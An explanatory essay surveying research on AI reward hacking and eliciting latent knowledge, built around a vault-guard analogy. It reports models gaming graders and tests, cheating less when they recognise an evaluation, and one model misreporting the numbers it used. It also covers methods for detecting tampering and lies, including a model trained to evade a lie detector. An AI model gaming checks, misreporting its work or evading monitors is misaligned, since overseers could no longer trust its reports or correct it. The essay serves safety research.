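Experiments on smaller models have found that gaming can either increase or decrease with model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes models trained with a grader that they could exploit. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, gamed the grader in 8% of cases, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so in 45% to 50%. The smallest model also showed little sign of predicting what the grader would accept, which suggests that it lacked the skill to cheat.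 *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models gamed their rewards less. The lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on clean data with a more reliable reward.

These two experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that gaming rises and then falls as models grow. There is firmer evidence that models game their tests more often when the tasks are harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) created text games with ways to cheat that a program could detect with certainty. For most of the five models it tested, the rate of cheating rose steadily as the games became harder. Agents that kept a memory from one game to the next also tended to keep cheating once they had started.

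The simple model leaves out how willing an agent is to cheat. It treats cheating as a last resort, but o3 copied the identifiers when an honest solution was only a few commands longer, and Fable 5 copied changes that an older model had managed to write. Training can make an agent more or less willing to take a shortcut, and it may have made DeepSeek-R1-Zero more willing. Skill at predicting a grader makes gaming possible but doesn't determine whether a model will do it. In the experiment on exploitable graders, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions was the best of the models compared at predicting the grader, yet it gamed the grader less than the other models trained to follow instructions.

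### Low rates in the newest models

The fall that Luo and colleagues observed continues in the most recent measurements. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a 25-scenario test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

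Such a wide difference between companies suggests that training choices matter a great deal, though model size may also play a part, since Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones. Gray Swan's definition is also broad enough to include harm that could come from carelessness, such as when an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A low rate across 25 scenarios is good evidence of how a model behaves in those scenarios, but weaker evidence about tricks they don't include.

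A low rate may also depend on whether the model recognises the test. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a set of environments built to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but this fell to 7% when peralice added a line telling it that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

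On an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the weakness. In some of the tempting environments, it also falsely claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The model's account was so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader had made a mistake. The post calls all of these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work.

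Fable 5.2 may respond to the added line because it behaves better when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour, as a reward-seeker would, or because it reads the line as a hint about what the user wants and complies. Telling models not to cheat can also reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks each, which they were meant to solve without looking up the answers. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

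Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version of those instructions, and four cheated more under some versions than without them. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. Each version was tested on 23 tasks, so a single task changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points, and the results for individual models are less reliable than the overall fall in cheating.

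The newest models could therefore be much more honest, better at recognising tests, or both. Researchers can't tell which by counting violations unless they also have a test the model doesn't recognise.

### Low risk because of limited ability

More capable models may be harder to declare safe, judging by an independent review from October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

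The reviewers called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Catastrophic harm is a much narrower subject than gaming a programming test, so this judgement doesn't show whether stronger models cheat more often, but it is relevant to what happens when they do. A weak model that deceives its overseer can do only limited damage. If we expect models to be safe mainly because of that limit, we have less reason to expect it as they become more capable, unless alignment or oversight also improves.

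Those limits were already changing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it judged it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

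## Can better sensors and AI assistance make up for what the overseer cannot see?

The obvious remedy for a faked camera image is more cameras. The vault's owner could point several at one another, so that if someone tampered with one, another would record it. She could also put scales under the diamond and pay people to study the footage. One reader of ARC's work suggested shining a beam of a particular colour through the diamond and measuring how the light spreads around the room. That pattern would change if someone removed the diamond, no matter what they had taped to the camera lens.

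Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a good precaution, but they don't want to rely on them. They want a training method that works in the worst case, and sensors that are enough for one AI might fail against a more sophisticated one. They also think it is needlessly dangerous if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own AI guard, which would be searching for ways to fool her and not telling her what it knows.

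Adding sensors can make faking less reliable than guarding. In the earlier example, the strong AI succeeds 98% of the time at guarding and 99.9% of the time at faking a camera image. Suppose the overseer gives REWARD only if every sensor reports a diamond, and the AI has to fool each sensor separately. Its chance of fooling *k* sensors is then 0.999ᵏ. With 20 sensors that is 98.02%, so faking still earns REWARD slightly more often than guarding. With 21 it is 97.9%, and training favours guarding. But if the AI's success rate at faking each sensor rises to 99.99% and its guarding doesn't improve, the overseer needs 203 sensors. If faking stays at 99.9% and guarding improves to 99%, 11 are enough.

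This calculation assumes that the sensors are independent. If all 21 send their readings through one computer, an AI that controls the computer can fake every reading at once, and the sensors are no more useful than a single camera.

Ordinary security is usually good enough if it has enough checks that fail for different reasons. A bank doesn't need defences against every conceivable burglar, and by the earlier calculation an overseer who walks into the vault after a few per cent of runs may be checking often enough. The Astral Codex Ten essay rules this reply out by assuming that people can never be fully sure of their information. That assumption is too pessimistic for a diamond that someone can pick up and examine, but more reasonable when every check runs through equipment that the AI understands better than its overseers do.

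The overseer can also keep her checks secret. An AI faking a convincing scene then has to guess what she will look at, while an AI that keeps the diamond safe doesn't. Secrecy helps less as the AI gets better at predicting what she will check.

Developers could avoid the problem by refusing to build an AI whose plans nobody can follow. But Christiano and colleagues worry that such AIs may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one anyway.

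### Putting capability on the overseer's side

An overseer could use AI to help her judge. One assistant might go through the footage frame by frame while another searches the camera's software for flaws. Greater capability would then improve her judgment as well as an AI's ability to fake the footage.

ARC's counterexample to this plan is that explaining what a network has learned might take far more computation than training it. Training can make a network's predictions good without producing an explanation that a person could follow. For example, a program can learn to predict the shape a protein folds into without explaining why it folds that way, and an assistant would have to do science to explain it. If training the vault's AI takes 100 units of computation and explaining what it has learned takes 1,000, a company that insists on the explanation uses eleven times as much computation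 as a competitor that doesn't. ARC wants a method that takes little more computation than ordinary training, so that nobody is tempted to skip it.

The counterexample shows that this approach could take an impractical amount of resources, but not that it usually would. The overseer can also reject a plan without understanding everything the AI has learned. She only has to find out that, under the plan, the picture on her screen would no longer depend on what is in the room.

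ARC considered a kind of help that needs less computation, in which a computer searches for changes to people's own picture of the world that would improve their predictions. With about as much computation as the original training, this search might produce a picture that gives extremely accurate predictions. But the picture might not contain any concepts that people recognise, such as "diamond" or "robber", and then nobody could use it to label a run.

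Debate is another way to use capability for oversight. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. The AI arguing that the diamond is gone can point out that the shadows in the picture never move, so the judge only has to look at the shadows instead of discovering the photograph on the lens herself. As AIs become more capable, the one exposing the deception improves along with the one attempting it.

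Debate depends on evidence that the judge can check. Suppose she believes the camera unless one of the AIs shows her such evidence against it. If such evidence exists for 90% of fakes and the opponent always finds it, an AI defending a fake wins 10% of its debates. But if the AI fakes images through a property of transistors that no physicist understands, the judge hears one AI say the camera's memory is corrupt and the other deny it, and she can't check which is right. If only 20% of fakes leave evidence she can check, the AI defending a fake wins 80% of the time.

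### The vault as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, introduced the first laboratory version of the vault. It has four tasks in which several measurements are meant to show whether an event happened. In some examples, every measurement is positive even though the event did not happen. The researchers call these fake positives, and a detector has to distinguish them from real positives.

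In the task closest to the original story, a short Python program puts a Diamond object into a list called "vault". A protector and a robber then each run a few commands. Three lines at the end print the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should contain the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code for the other two readings so that they always look right. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three readings still indicate that it is there.

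| Task | Measurements | A fake positive | Best detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Code removes the diamond and alters the readings | Much better than simple methods |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's three checks on the company's money | The AI forges the bank's website and its records | Better than simple methods, far from perfect |
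| Rewritten texts | Whether the text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | A different instruction added the same features | Better than simple methods, well short of the ceiling |
| Program correctness | Results of test cases | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No better than simple methods |

The detector starts from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, including the false ones. It also has a trusted set of easy examples without tampering, but no labels showing which of the harder examples are fake. An overseer is in the same position when they understood what a weak guard was doing but can no longer follow a strong one.

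Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They use a detector trained on the true answers as the ceiling. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond detectors, since its summary says that four methods nearly matched the ceiling, while a passage in the results says that none came close. On a similar scale, the underlying models scored 0.93 for the diamonds and 0.91 for the stories at predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, but only 0.75 for the texts and 0.80 for the programs. The detectors for the last two tasks therefore had less accurate models to work with.

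The best method on the stories uses failed tampering. An AI that tries to deceive three sensors will sometimes fool only one or two, and the readings will disagree. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where every reading was positive, and it flagged those in which the model's internal activity resembled its activity during failed tampering.

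Several sensors can help even when an AI can fool them all, because its failed attempts show what tampering looks like. The more often it fails, the more evidence the overseer gets. Suppose an AI fools each of three independent sensors 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 270 leave readings that disagree. If it fools each sensor 99.9% of the time, only about three do. An overseer who wants examples of failed tampering therefore has to collect them before the AI becomes good at tampering.

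The fakes in these benchmarks were also easier to detect than a real guard's would be, because the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves and didn't train any AI to avoid detection. They expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

### Is the diamond there for the normal reason?

ARC's own approach to detection compares the reasons behind the predictor's forecasts. Developers would collect many runs in which the diamond was certainly safe and explain how the predictor's internal numbers led it to forecast a diamond on the screen. For each new plan, they would check whether that explanation also accounts for the new forecast.

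In ARC's example, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber has made a fake that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation, that the diamond's atoms stay where they are, no longer accounts for the forecast, so the developers would reject the plan.

One reader objected that the most useful plans work for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug has to cure people in a new way, so a detector that rejected everything unusual would reject the drug. Christiano replied that the overseer should let the patient recover for a new reason, but should insist that the patient look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. ARC had only a possible strategy for separating new reasons for recovering from new reasons for looking healthy.

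Harmless reasons can also be rare. In an extreme example from ARC, the diamond's image stays steady for a billion equally common reasons, and a new run depends on only one of them. The detector can't distinguish that reason from tampering that accounted for one case in a billion, so it raises a false alarm. ARC considered such false alarms manageable because developers could ask the AI for plans that work for a more typical mixture of reasons.

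Roger and colleagues tried a crude method related to this idea. They trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping it would rate fakes as less like the trusted positives than real positives from the same untrusted set. The probe beat the simple methods on the stories and the rewritten texts, but on the stories it did somewhat worse than the probe trained on failed tampering.

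### Drawing out what a model knows

Other researchers have tried to recover information that a model has learned but doesn't disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction written in a simple code, and the third tailors its advice to the user's gender. All of them learned to deny having this information when asked directly. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. For the coded instruction, a model with 8 billion parameters audited one with 70 billion.

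The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the model's internal activity also helped in these two settings, but less. Nearly every technique failed on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

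These are some of the best results for a weak AI judging a stronger one, but the auditor had a lot of help. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it had five guesses at the coded instruction. For gender, it only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied secrets that nobody had planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, yet the models occasionally answer correctly. The researchers asked 90 questions about such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Models became more truthful when the researchers had them continue a text instead of using the usual chat format, or trained them to be honest about unrelated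 subjects, but no technique removed every falsehood.

The censored models also did almost as well as an uncensored model when the researchers asked them whether their own answers were false. Training a model to give false answers does not necessarily stop it from recognising them as false.

A lie-detector study from September 2026 looks for the answer inside the model. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. The method takes questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. It records the internal activity *x* at the end of each option and averages the difference between right and wrong options:

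*w* = average over known questions of (*x* for the correct option − average *x* for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is the product *x* · *w*, which is largest when the activity points in the same direction as *w*. The model appears to recognise the highest-scoring option as correct, even if it gives a different answer.

| Condition | How often the method found the correct answer |
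|---|---|
| Eight models told to hide answers they knew | 70–87% |
| The same models on questions they could not answer | 28–40% |
| A model that hides its abilities until it receives a password | 93% |
| A model before its developer removed some of its knowledge | 85% |
| The same model afterwards | 39% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the method can often tell a model that won't answer from one that can't. But Dingeto also trained a model to evade the method. The score fell to the level for questions the model didn't know, although the model could still answer 71% of the questions when given its trigger. If developers add such a detector to the training signal and punish the guard whenever the detector catches it lying, training can also reward the guard for internal activity that the detector misclassifies.

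All three experiments also used facts that people already know. The right answer to a biology question is also the answer a well-informed person would give, so a high score doesn't show whether the method has found what the model believes (the direct translator) or what the model expects such a person to believe (the human simulator). The two give different answers only on questions where people are wrong. The diamonds in Python come closer to testing the difference, because the measurements there diverge from the truth, but the researchers could still work out the truth by reading the code.

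### Telling the model who is judging

Another approach accepts that the overseer makes mistakes and tells the model about them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. For the vault, the description might be "this overseer sees only the camera image" or "this overseer inspects the pedestal". After training, the developers give the model a description of an ideal overseer and hope it behaves as that overseer would want.

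In an experiment published in August 2026, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 depending on how much the evaluator valued agreement. Models that never saw a description of the evaluator accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. Models that saw one and then learned that their new evaluator didn't value agreement at all accepted 21.6%. Their overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the models that saw no description. Six of the nine training runs behind this average worked well, but three hardly changed the model's habit of agreeing.

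This setting was favourable because honesty earned a higher reward than agreement whenever *s* was below 1, so the model had practice at being honest with strict evaluators. An overseer who only watches her screen gives the guard no such practice when it can fake the footage perfectly. If she inspects some runs and labels them accordingly, the method might teach the guard to behave on every run as it does on those.

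The other experiment was harder in this respect because every training article had a political slant. Naming the slant during training and asking for an unbiased writer afterwards raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions undid about half of the damage from the slanted articles.

The approach relies on a model's sensitivity to who is grading it, the trait that Højmark and colleagues measured as reward-seeking. It may therefore share a weakness with their experiment, since a capable model may not believe a description of an ideal overseer if it can see no sign of one.

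### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training models to report their own misconduct in a confession, a second output that follows the main answer and is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on a test loses nothing by admitting it, and the admission raises its reward. In the vault, the guard would get one reward for the camera's picture of the diamond and a separate reward for reporting that the camera was pointed at a photograph.

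According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, models broke the rules and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In some tests of cheating, they confessed to nearly 90% of violations. If the 4.4% is a share of all cases, as the wording suggests, the proportion of violations they failed to confess depends on how often they broke the rules. It would be a tenth if they broke them in 44% of cases, and half if they broke them in 8.8%.

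One critic called the method mostly a rediscovery of the baseline in ARC's contest, which also gave the AI a second output and rewarded it for true answers. A judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and may miss whatever the overseer missed. If the guard writes "Nothing unusual happened" after a perfect fake, the judge has no grounds for marking the confession down, so this method could also produce a human simulator.

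Defenders answered that a language model has already learned from human writing how honest people and deceivers behave, and that further training strengthens one pattern or the other. If most rewards favour honest reporting, a few mistaken ones may do little harm. Critics replied that this holds for random errors but not for predictable ones, which reward only the habit of telling judges what they expect to hear.

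Both sides can be right about different models. Supporters of confessions argue that honesty is the easiest option for a model, since a false account takes effort and may contradict the record. A sympathetic critic thought this was probably true of current models, which are poor at predicting which lies they can get away with. That critic expected the method to help catch flagrant cheating by early advanced systems, but to help much less with a superintelligence. This would count as failure for ARC, which wanted a solution for the worst case, but a company that wants to catch more cheating this year could still find the method useful.

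### If capability jumps

Soares argued in 2022 that tools for drawing out an AI's knowledge are likely to "fall off a cliff" just when its abilities start to extend far beyond its training. He compares them to brain scans used by scientists following our mammal ancestors through evolution. The scientists might learn to decode what the animals see and when they are hungry, but once one species invented language and abstract mathematics, the same methods couldn't interpret its thoughts about topology.

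His argument also applies to oversight tools that improve along with the AI. A reporter able to decode such an unfamiliar mind would itself have to be very capable, and developers would have to keep it honest through its own sudden improvement. He adds that the AI's new abilities may not come from the training procedure at all. Most human technology accumulated in culture and books while our genes hardly changed, and an AI might likewise improve through its own reasoning, where developers can't correct it by adjusting a score.

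Christiano found this too vague and asked for a specific example of a computation that would keep predicting the world correctly while an honest reporter could no longer follow it. ARC plans to update the reporter after every small step of training, so that it never has to interpret a completely unfamiliar AI. ARC had looked at several ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, including logical deduction and learning by trial and error after release, and saw no decisive obstacle in them.

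His request is fair, because an objection that names no mechanism gives researchers nothing to fix. But updating the reporter at every step helps only if the developers have a method that works each time, and nobody has found one for the hard cases. Dingeto's results also suggest that a failure could be hard to notice, because the lie detector gives the same weak signal whether a model has lost a fact, never learned it, or learned to hide it from the detector. If a model began to represent the world in a way the detector couldn't read, the overseer might conclude that the model had nothing to report.

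### Where the check is nearly the goal

Roger and colleagues mention games and formal proofs as tasks where training can reward the outcome itself instead of an indirect measurement. A game's rules determine who has won. The programming language Lean lets people write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step and reject a proof with a missing step, even if it looks convincing to a reader.

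Greater capability is much safer to reward when Lean checks the proofs. A stronger AI finds proofs that a weaker one would miss, and it gains nothing by making a bad proof more persuasive. Once Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem before they understand why it is true. The vault's owner can't rely on a plan in the same way, because the camera could show the diamond in place even if it had been stolen.

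People still have to state the theorem correctly. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. An AI asked to prove that the difference between two natural numbers is never negative could therefore give a valid proof, although the claim is false for ordinary subtraction. To catch this, someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof, so the evaluation problem becomes smaller. The developers also have to run the checker where the AI can't alter it.

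Most goals can't be written out this way. A proof that the diamond is safe would have to start from assumptions about the room, the camera and the thief, and Lean can check only what follows from them. One assumption might be that the image on the screen matches the room. A photograph on the lens would make that assumption false, and a valid proof could then conclude that the diamond is on its pedestal when the pedestal is empty.
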